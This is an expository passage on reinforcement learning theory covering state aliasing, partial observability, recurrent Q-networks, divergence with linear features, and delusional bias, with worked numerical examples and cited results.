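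If the true values within a group differ, the merged entry has an error that no amount of data or training can remove. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) accounts for this error in a related method that trains a neural network on state values instead of action values. It bounds the loss of the resulting policy by a sum of error terms. Merging states whose values differ (aliasing) sets a minimum on one of these terms, the error of fitting the network to its targets, and only a richer representation can lower that minimum.

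In the merged rooms, the lowest possible mean squared error for "take" is 64p(1 − p), which is 16 at p = 0.5 and 3.04 at p = 0.05. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore improves the fit to the agent's own data, but it also raises the error in the estimate for room 1, the better room, from 4 to 7.6. This is why bounds like Kolomeytsev's need a coverage assumption, meaning that the training data must not neglect states that matter to the policies under comparison.

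### States that are nearly alike

Exact agreement between states is rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied what happens when merged states are only similar. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the Q* values of any two merged states differ by at most ε for every action. The optimal policy of the merged process then loses at most

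2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the true optimal policy, whatever the starting state.

To see why, let D be the largest gap between a merged entry and the Q* value of any state in its group. The average of the group's Q* values is within ε of each of them. The merged entry differs from this average by at most γD, because its targets use merged values for the next states, which are off by at most D and are discounted by γ. Therefore D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). The action with the highest merged value can be worse than the true best action by at most 2D, if its value is too high by D and the best action's is too low by D. Losing at most 2D at every step reduces the total discounted return by at most 2D/(1 − γ).

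At γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. No policy can earn more than 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05, or 0.5% of the possible range. At γ = 0.99, the Q* values must agree to within one part in 20,000 of the range. Abel and colleagues also give a bound for merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of each other. This bound grows with the number of states because small differences in many transition probabilities can add up. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, it is about 180,000ε.

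These are worst cases, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Suppose that in room 2, taking pays 10 − δ instead of 2. Going down is then the better choice until δ reaches about 1.11, so merging the rooms loses nothing up to that point. Beyond it, the loss is 0.9δ − 1, which is 0.8 at δ = 2 and 6.2 at δ = 8, the original example.

The bound applies to the best policy of the merged process, and a learning algorithm may not find that policy. R-Max, for example, learns a model of the process and plans with it. It assumes that any action it has tried fewer than m times leads to the highest conceivable return, and after m tries it fixes its estimate of that action's effects. This optimism makes the agent explore efficiently when every state has its own entry, but the agent can get stuck forever when states are merged, even if the merged states have identical Q* values.

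Here is an example with three states, A, B and C, and γ = 0.9. In every state, "work" pays 1 and leads to B, while "rest" pays 0. Resting leads from A to C, and from B or C to B. Working is therefore worth 10 and resting 9 in all three states. The agent merges A and B. Nothing is random, so m = 1 is enough. The agent knows only that no reward exceeds 2, so it values untried actions at 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Suppose it makes the following moves:

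1. It starts in A and rests, which leads to C. Its model now says that resting in the merged group leads to C.
2. It works in C and arrives in B.
3. It works in B, which it has not yet tried in the merged group, and receives 1.
4. It has still never rested in C, so C looks worth 20. Resting in the merged group therefore looks worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, while working looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. The agent rests.

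Resting in B leads back to B, but R-Max has already fixed its estimate for this action, so the agent rests forever and earns nothing when it could earn 1 at every step. Q-learning keeps revising its entries, so if it keeps trying both actions in the same process, its entries for the merged group approach the correct values of 10 and 9.

Some optimistic algorithms are more robust. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that, for two that keep updating their estimates, a flawed merging increases the reward lost during learning by a limited amount, even if the agent does not know how large the flaw is. Dong and colleagues showed the same for an optimistic form of Q-learning in 2019. The 2026 paper counts a merging as exact only if it satisfies bisimulation. Merging A and B fails this test because resting leads from A to C but from B back to B.

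### Trading accuracy for experience

Merging can be worthwhile even when it distorts the values, because the agent needs less experience to learn a smaller table. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this trade-off. A finer grouping can represent better policies, but the agent has to learn about more groups in the same number of training steps.

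*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) turns the trade-off into a rule for when to split groups. It bounds the error in the learned values by

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error is how far the merged table is from solving its own Bellman equation, and it shrinks with experience. The abstraction error measures how different the merged states are, so it stays the same until the grouping changes. The agent should therefore begin with coarse groups and refine them once the learning error falls below the abstraction error.

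An agent can also adjust its groups gradually. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan did this with soft groups, alternating between learning the group values and changing each state's membership probabilities to reduce the error in that state's Bellman equation. They tested the method on randomly generated 20-state processes with no choice of actions. The adjustment reduced the error, and runs with more groups ended with lower error.

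A good grouping of states can reduce the experience an agent needs. *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch, 2026) compares ordinary Q-learning with Q-learning on groups defined by hand-written logical rules. In one task, the agent had to stack 20 blocks in a given order. The rules sorted all arrangements of the blocks into six groups, such as those in which the next block and the top of the unfinished tower are both free. An episode counted as a success if the agent did at least as well as the worst case of unstacking everything and then building the tower. The table shows the median success rate over 20 runs in the last 500 episodes, and includes three grid worlds in which the agent has to find its way through several rooms.

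| Task | Q-learning with merged states | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking 20 blocks | 97% | 0% |
| Grid world with a locked door | 100% | 2% |
| Grid world with four rooms | 100% | 4% |
| Grid world with a chain of rooms | 100% | 3% |

The rules account for much of these results. They merge actions as well as states, and one merged action puts the next missing block on the unfinished tower. In the grid worlds, the rules compute a shortest path through the rooms and describe the agent's situation relative to the next point on that path. They therefore supplied part of the solution before learning began. The six groups for the blocks also do not preserve the optimal policy, and Bankosegger and colleagues point out that Q-learning on such groups is not guaranteed in general to converge or to find the best policy. Ordinary Q-learning with a full table has both guarantees, but it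 made almost no progress on any of the four tasks within the same number of episodes.

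## Inputs that hide part of the state

An agent can end up with merged states even if its designer did not merge any. If its observation leaves out something that matters, states that differ only in that way look the same, so the agent has to give them the same action values. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forwards. Whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, which it cannot see.

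A decision process of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the usual five parts plus a set of observations and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The states still satisfy the Markov condition, but the observations usually don't. In principle, the agent could base its choices on the belief state, which is the probability of each state given everything the agent has seen and done so far. The belief state does satisfy the condition. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, note that calculating it requires a model of the process, which a Q-learning agent does not have. The agent therefore has to use some simpler summary of its history.

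### Why look-alike states attract the agent

Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named the problem **perceptual aliasing** in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. Their agent moved blocks and registered only the few it was attending to, so very different arrangements could produce the same internal description. The agent needed an accurate description to learn the task, but it had to know the task to decide which blocks to look at. Ordinary Q-learning did little better than random choice.

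A corridor of four cells illustrates the problem. The agent starts in cell 4 and can step right through cells 3, 2 and 1 to a goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, stepping left in cell 4 has no effect, and γ is 0.9. Stepping right is always best, and its value in cell 4 is 7.29. Suppose that cells 1 and 4 look the same to the agent, so they share one table entry for stepping left and one for stepping right, and let V be the larger of these two values.

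In cell 3, stepping left leads straight to a cell with the shared appearance, so the agent values that step at 0.9V. Stepping right leads to cell 2 and then to cell 1, so the agent values it at 0.9 × 0.9 × V = 0.81V. Left therefore looks better for any positive V, and the greedy agent moves back and forth between cells 4 and 3 forever and earns nothing. If half of the updates for stepping right in the shared entry come from cell 1, V settles at 8.40. In cell 3, the agent then values left at 7.56 and right at 6.81, while the true values are 6.56 and 8.1.

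The error comes from bootstrapping. The one-step target for stepping left uses the value estimate for the agent's next observation. That estimate is high because of rewards the agent collected in cell 1. Cell 4 looks valuable because it resembles a cell next to the goal.

Whitehead and Ballard let the agent look around before each move and changed the learning rule so that ambiguous descriptions no longer distorted the values. Their agent learned easy instances of the task first and built on them. The method relied on a deterministic world, though, and most later work gives the agent a memory instead. In the corridor, remembering one previous observation is enough, because cells 1 and 4 look alike but only cell 1 can be reached directly from cell 2.

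### Stacked frames and windows of history

The simplest memory is a stack of recent observations. If the ball in Pong is at column 40 in one frame and column 43 in the next, it is moving right at three columns per frame, which neither frame shows alone. This is why DQN received four frames at a time. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, examined the 49 Atari games DQN had been trained on and found none that was still partially observable with four frames.

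In a table, the same idea means one entry for every combination of the last few observations and actions. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, proved that, given enough exploration, Q-learning with such a table converges to the values of an approximate decision process. As with merged states, these values depend on the behaviour policy.

They also proved that if the process has a property called filter stability, the resulting policy is close to optimal, with a gap that shrinks at a known rate as the window grows. Filter stability roughly means that two observers who start with different beliefs about the state come to agree after seeing the same observations and actions, so what happened before the window hardly matters.

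In the T-maze, a standard test of memory, a sign at the start shows the agent whether to turn up or down at the far end of a corridor whose cells all look alike. Two observers who disagree about the sign will still disagree at the junction. Sinha and colleagues show that with a corridor of 2n cells, the agent's window of recent observations and actions must cover more than 2n steps. The number of histories to learn values for grows exponentially with the window's length. With two observations and two actions, a window that reaches ten steps back has more than two million possible histories.

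### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network avoids storing the whole window. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at each step with the latest observation. Hausknecht and Stone built the deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) by replacing one layer of DQN with an LSTM layer of the same size. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with learned gates that control what it keeps and discards. DRQN received one frame at a time.

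Hausknecht and Stone made the games partially observable by blanking each screen with probability 0.5, so that they flickered. Estimating the ball's speed requires at least two visible frames. A stack of four frames contains two only 69% of the time, and a stack of ten does 99% of the time. They trained DRQN on sequences of ten steps and compared it in flickering Pong with a DQN that received ten stacked frames, so both had the same history. DRQN scored 12.1 and DQN scored −9.9, in a game where scores run from −21 to 21.

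Pong was an exception. On flickering Beam Rider, DRQN scored 618 and DQN 1,686, and the differences in the other eight games were not statistically significant. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence has no systematic advantage over stacking frames during training. But when they trained both networks on normal games and tested them on flickering ones, DRQN kept more of its score than DQN.

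In later experiments, the benefit of recurrence also depends on what is hidden. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares recurrent and memoryless agents that learn to choose drug doses for a simulated patient. The two kinds perform similarly when all variables are visible. When the number of normal cells is hidden and noise is added to the observations, the recurrent agents do much better, and the memoryless ones often lose their early gains later in training.

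A recurrent network's memory may need little or no training. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave recurrent units random weights, froze them, and trained only the other layers. On 18 memory tasks, using an on-policy version of deep Q-learning, linear recurrent units earned an average return of 0.464 when frozen and 0.458 when trained. GRUs kept 89% of their trained return when frozen.

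A linear recurrent unit can be useful even when its random weights are frozen. At each step, it multiplies its old value by a factor slightly smaller than 1 in size and adds the new input. With a factor of 0.99, a signal fades to 8% of its strength after 256 steps, and with 0.999 to 77%. A random mixture of such factors therefore preserves early signals in some form, and the trained layers only have to learn to extract them. Training the layers between the frozen units mattered more, raising the return from 0.392 to 0.464.

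In a separate test with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, the agent had to recall a single bit after a delay. It did so perfectly for delays of up to 256 steps with the frozen linear unit and up to 512 with the trained one, so training still helps with the longest delays.

### Replaying experience with a memory

DQN trains on random samples from a store of past experience, the replay buffer. This is awkward for a recurrent network, because its output at any step depends on its hidden state, which in turn depends on everything that came before. There are several ways to supply the missing hidden state:

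- **Replay whole episodes.** The network starts at the beginning and carries its hidden state forward. Successive updates then come from similar situations, which random sampling is supposed to prevent.
- **Start from zero.** The network starts at a random point with an empty memory, so it has trouble learning anything that spans more steps than the sampled sequence. Hausknecht and Stone found that this and replaying whole episodes worked about equally well.
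- **Store the hidden state.** The buffer keeps the hidden state from when the agent had the experience. The stored state becomes stale as the network's weights change.
- **Burn in.** The network first runs through some earlier steps to rebuild its hidden state, without learning from them. This costs extra computation.

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) examines staleness and introduces R2D2, an agent that quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games and was the first to exceed human-level performance in 52 of them. Each training batch in R2D2 required 15,360 passes through the image-processing layers, according to *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025).

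Clark and colleagues reduced this to 512 by processing only the current frame with trainable layers. A fixed image classifier, pretrained on ordinary photographs, encodes each past frame once, and an LSTM reads the last 160 encodings. The classifier never changes, so its stored outputs stay valid. The method raised a strong non-recurrent agent's average Atari score by 35.6%, and performance improved with longer histories up to about 80 to 160 steps. The benefit varied a lot between tasks, and an older agent, Rainbow, gained nothing from this memory or an ordinary LSTM.

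Staleness also seems to do less harm than one might expect. When Clark and colleagues stored encodings from the network they were training, performance fell only slightly, even though the encodings went stale.

### Remembering past actions

An agent's history includes its actions as well as its observations. If the two rooms of the running example look the same, the agent can still tell them apart by remembering whether it went up or down. DRQN received only screens, but Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, fed the LSTM pairs of actions and observations.

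Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, found that how a recurrent network combines the last action with its other inputs makes a difference. They compared networks with no action input to two main alternatives. An additive network adds a term for the last action to the sum that each unit computes. A multiplicative network has a separate set of weights for each action.

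The Ring World test is a circle of ten cells that look alike except for one, so the agent has to keep count of its moves. Suppose a unit should be on only when the agent is in cell 5. It must be on after a clockwise move from cell 4 or an anticlockwise move from cell 6, and off after the opposite moves from those cells. An additive unit switches on when the sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Together, the two "on" sums contain the same four terms as the two "off" sums, so the "on" sums cannot both be above the threshold while the "off" sums are both below it. An additive network can solve this with separate units for each combination of cell and last action, but a multiplicative one can use one set of weights to shift the count forwards and another to shift it back.

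Schlegel and colleagues gave all the networks about the same number of weights:

| Task | What the agent has to remember | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ring World | Its position on the circle | Multiplicative most accurate |
| T-maze with compass moves | The sign at the start | No benefit from action input |
| T-maze with turning | The sign and its own heading | Multiplicative best; networks without action input failed to learn |
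| Lunar Lander, angular speed hidden | How fast the craft is rotating | Multiplicative learned fastest |

In the T-maze with compass moves, the sign means the same thing whatever the agent does next, so past actions add little; they matter when the agent's own movements change what its observations mean. The multiplicative network is also much larger at scale. With 18 actions, 1,024 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, it would need about 38 million weights, while the additive one would need 2 million.

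### Policies that change with time

A stationary policy always responds to the same state in the same way. In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one such policy is optimal, but this is not always true when the agent acts on an incomplete summary of its history. Sinha and colleagues call such a summary an **agent state**, a term that covers frame stacks, windows and recurrent hidden states.

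Suppose two rooms, A and B, look identical, and the agent moves to the other room at every step, whatever it does. Pressing "left" gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and pressing "right" does the reverse. The agent starts in A, has no memory, and discounts by 0.9. Always pressing left gives a reward at every second step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. No other stationary policy does better, even if it chooses at random. Alternating between left and right, starting with left, would give a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 10.

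Q-learning with one entry per action cannot find this policy. If it explores at random, each action gives a reward of 1 half the time, so both entries settle at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Adding the last action to the agent state does not help, because randomly chosen actions carry no information about the room. All the entries still settle at 5, although a stationary policy that always presses the other button would now get a return of 10.

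Sinha and colleagues' periodic Q-learning keeps several tables and uses them in turn. With a period of two, the target for the even-step table uses the odd-step table, and vice versa. In the example, the even-step table learns 10 for left and 9 for right, and the odd-step table learns the reverse. These values are correct because the step count identifies the room the agent is in.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the tables converge, again to values that depend on the behaviour policy. They tested the method on a process with six states and two observations. Each column below shows the return of the learned policy for one behaviour policy:

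| Method | Best possible | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 6.793 | 6.793 | 1.064 | 0.532 |
| Ordinary Q-learning (period 1) | 2.633 | 0 | 1.064 | 2.633 |

Periodicity thus raises the best possible result but does not guarantee that the agent reaches it, and Sinha and colleagues leave open how to choose a good behaviour policy. Longer periods are not always better. In another of their examples, the best policy earns 4.0 with period 1, 7.5 with period 3 and 6.2 with period 4. The agent also needs separate experience to learn each extra table. But a periodic policy can do things that a window cannot. In the T-maze, a policy with period 3 can reach the goal in a corridor of any length.

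### Removing an input after training

One can also ask how much a trained network relies on a particular input. Hansen (2016), in *Using Deep Q-Learning to Control Optimization Hyperparameters*, trained a deep Q-network to adjust the step size of an optimisation method that was itself training a small speech-recognition network. At each step, the Q-network received six numbers and chose whether to halve the step size or accept the current result. Hansen then set one input at a time to zero, the middle of its scaled range, without retraining:

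| Input set to zero | Final error | Times it halved the step size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 51 |
| Current error | 1.96 | 320 |
| Size of the gradient | 1.98 | 273 |
| Agreement between successive directions | 2.04 | 364 |

Each removal made the network halve the step size at least five times as often and led to a worse result. Two standard hand-written rules for choosing the step size reached 1.98 and 2.04, so removing one input could eliminate the network's advantage over them.

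Hansen concluded that the network depends on every one of these features. This is true of the trained network, but the test does not show that the task requires them. The network was trained with all six inputs, and replacing one with a constant zero may have produced combinations that never occurred in training. A network trained from the start without that input might have learned the task from the other five.

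## Linear features, divergence and inconsistent greedy choices

Merged tables and frame stacks still keep a separate entry for each group of situations. A more flexible way to share experience is to describe every state and action by a list of numbers, φ(s, a), called **features**, and to compute the action value as a weighted sum of them:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Someone chooses the features in advance, and the agent learns only the weights w. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. A table that merges states into groups has one feature per group-action pair.

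The Q-learning update now changes weights instead of entries:

w ← w + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of w·φ(s′, a′) − w·φ(s, a) ] · φ(s, a)

The bracket holds the same error as before, and the factor φ(s, a) changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. This is called a **semi-gradient** update because it differentiates the squared error through the estimate but treats the target as fixed, although the target depends on the same weights. Because states and actions share weights, an update can change its own target even when the next state is different, which cannot happen in a table.

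### One weight, two states

A minimal example of divergence has a single weight w and two states with one action each. The first state has feature 1, so its value is w, and the second has feature 2, so its value is 2w. The first state leads to the second, and the episode ends on the next step. Both rewards are 0, so the true values are 0, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

Suppose the agent updates only on the first step. The target is 0 + γ · 2w and the estimate is w, so

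w ← w + α · (2γw − w) = w · [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.098. Starting from 1, w reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates. Each update moves the estimate towards its target, but the target moves almost twice as far in the same direction. A smaller step size only delays the growth. With α = 0.01, w takes about 960 updates to reach the same value. The weight grows for any γ above 1/2.

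Now add the second state's step. Its target is 0, its estimate is 2w and its feature is 2, so

w ← w + α · (0 − 2w) · 2 = w · (1 − 4α)

which multiplies w by 0.6. One update of each kind multiplies it by 0.659, and after 20 such pairs w has fallen from 1 to less than 0.0003. An agent learning from its own complete episodes always gets this correction, since whenever it leaves the first state it goes on to leave the second. For w to grow at this step size, the data must contain at least six updates of the first step for each update of the second.

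### Baird's counterexample

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, gave an example in which the values diverge even though the agent updates on every transition equally often. States 1 to 5 all lead to state 6, which leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. Each state's value combines its own weight with one shared by all six states.

Suppose γ is 0.99, state 6 has a value of 100, and the other states have a value of 0. The updates in states 1 to 5 each have an error of 99, and the update in state 6 has an error of −1. The shared weight therefore gets five large increases and one small decrease, and its net rise also raises the value of state 6. If the values are w₀ + 2wᵢ in the first five states and 2w₀ + w₆ in the sixth, the weights diverge under small steps whenever γ exceeds 14/15, or about 0.933, but settle at γ = 0.9.

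The divergence comes from how often each state appears in the data, not from having too few features, since seven weights for six states are enough to express any table of values. An agent that followed the transitions would reach state 6 and stay there, so nearly all its updates would push the shared weight down. Baird also built a version with two actions per state in which Q-learning itself diverges, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recounts.

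### Why the source of the data matters

*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) studies such updates in temporal-difference learning, which estimates the state values of a fixed policy and so has no maximum in its target. The weights converge with probability 1 if the agent updates on states as its policy visits them, the features are linearly independent, and the step sizes shrink suitably.

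On average, learning combines two operations. The Bellman update computes a target for every state, and fitting replaces these targets with the closest values the features can express. Here, the distance between two sets of values is the root of their average squared difference, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. Fitting cannot increase this distance because it is a perpendicular projection, which never lengthens a vector. The Bellman update multiplies the distance by at most γ, because in the long run the policy's next states have the same frequencies as its current ones. The two operations together are therefore a contraction.

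When the data don't come from the policy's own distribution, the fit weights states differently than the Bellman update requires. In the two-state example, a fit to the first state alone ignores the second, but the target depends only on the second. Two values of w that differ by 1 give targets that differ by 1.98. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state that for every sampling distribution other than the policy's own, the method diverges on some process with some linear features. They also built a nonlinear approximator that diverges on the policy's own data, but called it somewhat contrived. These results don't settle whether neural networks diverge in practice.

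Even when learning converges, the values may not be the best the features allow. With one-step targets, the final error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest achievable error, or 10 times at γ = 0.9 and 100 times at γ = 0.99. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 mixes longer stretches of actual reward into the targets and lowers this factor to (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ). The factor is 1.9 at γ = λ = 0.9 and 1 at λ = 1, where bootstrapping disappears.

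Sutton's name for the dangerous combination is the **deadly triad**: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* put the rule as "Any two are OK, but not all three". The two-state example obeys it, again with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1:

| What the agent uses | What happens |
|---|---|
| All three parts of the triad | w grows by a factor of 1.098 per update |
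| A separate entry for each state | The first value settles at 0.99 times the second's starting value |
| The whole return as the target | w shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per update |
| Both steps, as often as they occur | w shrinks by a factor of 0.659 per episode |

The rule applies most clearly when the policy is fixed, because an on-policy agent that also improves its policy keeps changing the data it learns from. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), proved that the weights of one-step SARSA cannot diverge but may oscillate forever within a bounded region.

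### Repairs and their costs

Baird's own repair was the **residual gradient**, which follows the slope of the squared error through the target as well as the estimate. In the two-state example with only the first step, the error is (2γ − 1)w, so the update becomes

w ← w · [1 − α(2γ − 1)²]

and w shrinks by a factor of 0.904 each time. The method is real gradient descent and therefore stable, but it can be very slow. In a room that pays nothing and leads back to itself, the ordinary update removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the error and the residual gradient only α(1 − γ)², which is 100 times less at γ = 0.99.

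It also needs two independent samples of the next state for each update when transitions are random, and an agent acting in the world gets only one. Using the same sample twice gives wrong answers even in a table with a separate value for each state. Suppose a door leads with equal odds to a room that pays 10 or a room that pays 2, with no discounting. The values that minimise the average squared error are 6 for the door, which is correct, but 8 and 4 for the rooms instead of 10 and 2. Moving the rooms' values closer together reduces the error at the door, which lowers the average even though the rooms' values become less accurate.

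**Gradient-corrected methods**, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2009, avoid the double sample. They minimise only the part of the Bellman error that the features can express, using a second set of weights to estimate it. In the two-state example, the correction gives the same factor of 0.904 once the second set has caught up. Rawat notes that these methods need twice as many weights and a second step size to tune. Their guarantee is for evaluating a fixed policy. Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, points out that it doesn't directly cover the case with a maximum, where the target policy changes along with the weights.

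Regularised Q-learning, in the version that Rawat credits to Lim and Lee (2024), pulls all weights towards zero by subtracting αηw at each update. With enough regularisation the updates are a contraction again, which requires η above 0.98 in the two-state example. But a penalty strong enough to guarantee stability can distort the values badly. With η = 1, an action with feature 1 that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode would get a value of 5, because that is where the penalty balances the error.

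Another approach keeps the targets fixed for a time by computing them from an old copy of the weights, which the agent refreshes periodically. This copy is called a target network even when the model is linear. It does not by itself prevent divergence in the two-state example, where each refresh multiplies w by 1.98 if the agent fits w fully between refreshes. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a variant that also truncates the estimates to a fixed range, which can keep them finite but does not ensure that they are correct. The variant is provably stable and needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε, up to an error that depends on the features.

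Complete refitting and gradient steps can each converge on a problem where the other diverges. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives an example of each case. The first is a two-state process with features 1 and −10, where 99% of the updates come from the first state and γ is 0.9. Complete refitting multiplies the weight by about −4 each round, while the averaged gradient step with α = 0.1 takes it to the correct value, 0, in one step. In the second example, a single state with feature 10, refitting converges and gradient steps with α = 0.5 diverge. They diverge only because the step size is too large, and they would converge with α = 0.01.

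### Conditions for convergence

Unmodified Q-learning with linear features has no general guarantee of convergence, a point that *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) repeats. The equation that the weights should solve may have no solution, or several. The algorithm does converge under some conditions.

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave a condition under which Q-learning with linear features converges for a fixed behaviour policy. They later corrected the condition and its proof. In the corrected version, Σ is the average of φφᵀ, the matrix of pairwise feature products, over the actions the behaviour policy takes, and Σ* is the same average over greedy actions. Q-learning converges if Σ exceeds 2γ²Σ* by some margin, in the matrix sense, for every choice of weights. Roughly,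 the condition requires the features of the actions in the data to outweigh those of any greedy policy, and by more as γ approaches 1.

Melo and colleagues expect this condition to hold only rarely in practice. If all actions have feature vectors of the same length, it requires γ to be below 1/√2, about 0.71. One-hot features all have length 1, so a full table fails the condition at γ = 0.9, even though Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning converges in that case. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but far from necessary.

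Lee and Lim's 2026 result, which extends the switching-system analysis of tabular Q-learning to linear features, comes closer to the algorithm's actual behaviour. It uses the joint spectral radius, which measures how fast the error can grow in the long run under any sequence of switches between greedy policies. If the joint spectral radius is below 1, a unique solution exists and the weights converge to it exponentially fast, apart from sampling noise. With a single action, this test reduces to checking the spectral radius of one matrix. In the two-state example that value is 1.098, so the test correctly fails. With several actions, the test includes sequences of greedy policies that learning would never produce, so it can also fail on stable problems.

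Wang, also in 2026, restricts the features instead. One operation turns the weights into action values, and another turns updated action values back into weights. If neither can enlarge the largest difference between two inputs, the Bellman update remains a contraction. Averaging has this property, which is why Q-learning converges with merged and softly merged states. Features of 1 and 2 don't, because the second state's feature doubles any difference in w. Wang proves that, under this condition, the error from limited data falls roughly as 1/√n after n steps, leaving only the error due to the features. An analogous condition for neural networks concerns how strongly an update at one input changes the values at others.

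### Greedy choices that no policy can make

Q-learning can be stable and still produce a poor policy. Limited features restrict which greedy policies an agent can have, but the maximum in the Q-learning target is taken without that restriction. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error **delusional bias**.

Their example has four rooms in a row, two actions and no discounting. "Continue" leads to the next room, and in room 4 it pays 2 and ends the episode. "Stop" ends the episode with nothing, except in room 1, where it pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of taking the agent to room 4. Two weights, u and v, determine all the action values:

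| Room | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | 0.8u |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8u |
| 3 | 0 | −u |
| 4 | v | −u |

The best plan is to continue everywhere, which gives a return of 2. But continuing in room 2 requires u to be positive, and continuing in room 3 requires it to be negative, so no choice of weights gives this policy. The best policy the features allow stops in room 1 and continues in room 4, for a return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights u = −2 and v = 0.5 produce it.

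Q-learning doesn't find those weights. If the agent picks each action half the time, the learned weights settle at u ≈ −0.235 and v ≈ 0.279. In room 4, stopping then has a value of 0.279 and continuing has a value of 0.235, so the greedy agent stops there too and earns 0.3.

The conflict comes from the update for continuing in room 2. Its target is the best value in room 3, −u, which is positive only because u is negative. To match the target, the update has to raise 0.8u, which makes u less negative and so lowers the target. Meanwhile, the reward of 2 in room 4 pulls u towards −2, and u ends up as a compromise.

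Removing that single update fixes the result. The weights then settle at about u = −0.43 and v = 0.29, so the agent continues in room 4 and earns 0.5. The values are still far from correct, since continuing in room 4 is worth 2, not 0.43, but they rank the actions in the right order. The inaccurate features therefore don't explain the original failure. Lu and colleagues trace it to targets that assume choices no single policy can make together. Neither more data nor a larger network removes the problem, since any approximator of finite capacity has some combination of choices it cannot make.

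Their solution is to store several candidate values for each state and action, each with the set of weights that would justify it. When an update combines two values whose sets share no weights, the algorithm discards the combination. They prove that, with an exact table of such candidates, this method finds the best policy the features allow. In a four-by-four grid with four random features, the greedy policies of standard methods earned nothing in 9 of 10 runs, while the consistent method came close to the best possible return. In a five-by-five grid with five features, the standard methods failed in all 10 runs.

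Avoiding this bias requires extra bookkeeping and a check that the greedy choices are consistent. For linear features, the check means solving a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can do quickly, but for neural networks it is NP-hard. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) developed methods for deep Q-learning that need less computation. One adds a penalty that encourages targets to be consistent across training batches, and another trains several networks with different greedy choices. These methods reduce the bias but may not eliminate it.

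### When good features are not enough

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2020) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a problem can be hard for every algorithm, not only Q-learning, even when the features can express the right values.

Their argument uses a binary tree. The agent goes left or right 50 times, and exactly one of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) endings gives a reward of 1. At each level, the one state-action pair on the path to that ending has an optimal value of 1, and all the others have 0. Every pair has its own feature vector of length 1, chosen so that the dot product of any two different vectors is at most 0.1 in absolute value. About 14,000 features are enough, because a high-dimensional space has room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. If the weights at each level equal the feature vector of the pair on the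 rewarded path, the weighted sum is 1 for that pair and within 0.1 of 0 for all others.

The features can thus express the optimal values to within 0.1 and, by the same construction, the values of every other policy. But they are the same whichever ending gives the reward, so any algorithm has to try endings one by one, about 560 trillion on average.

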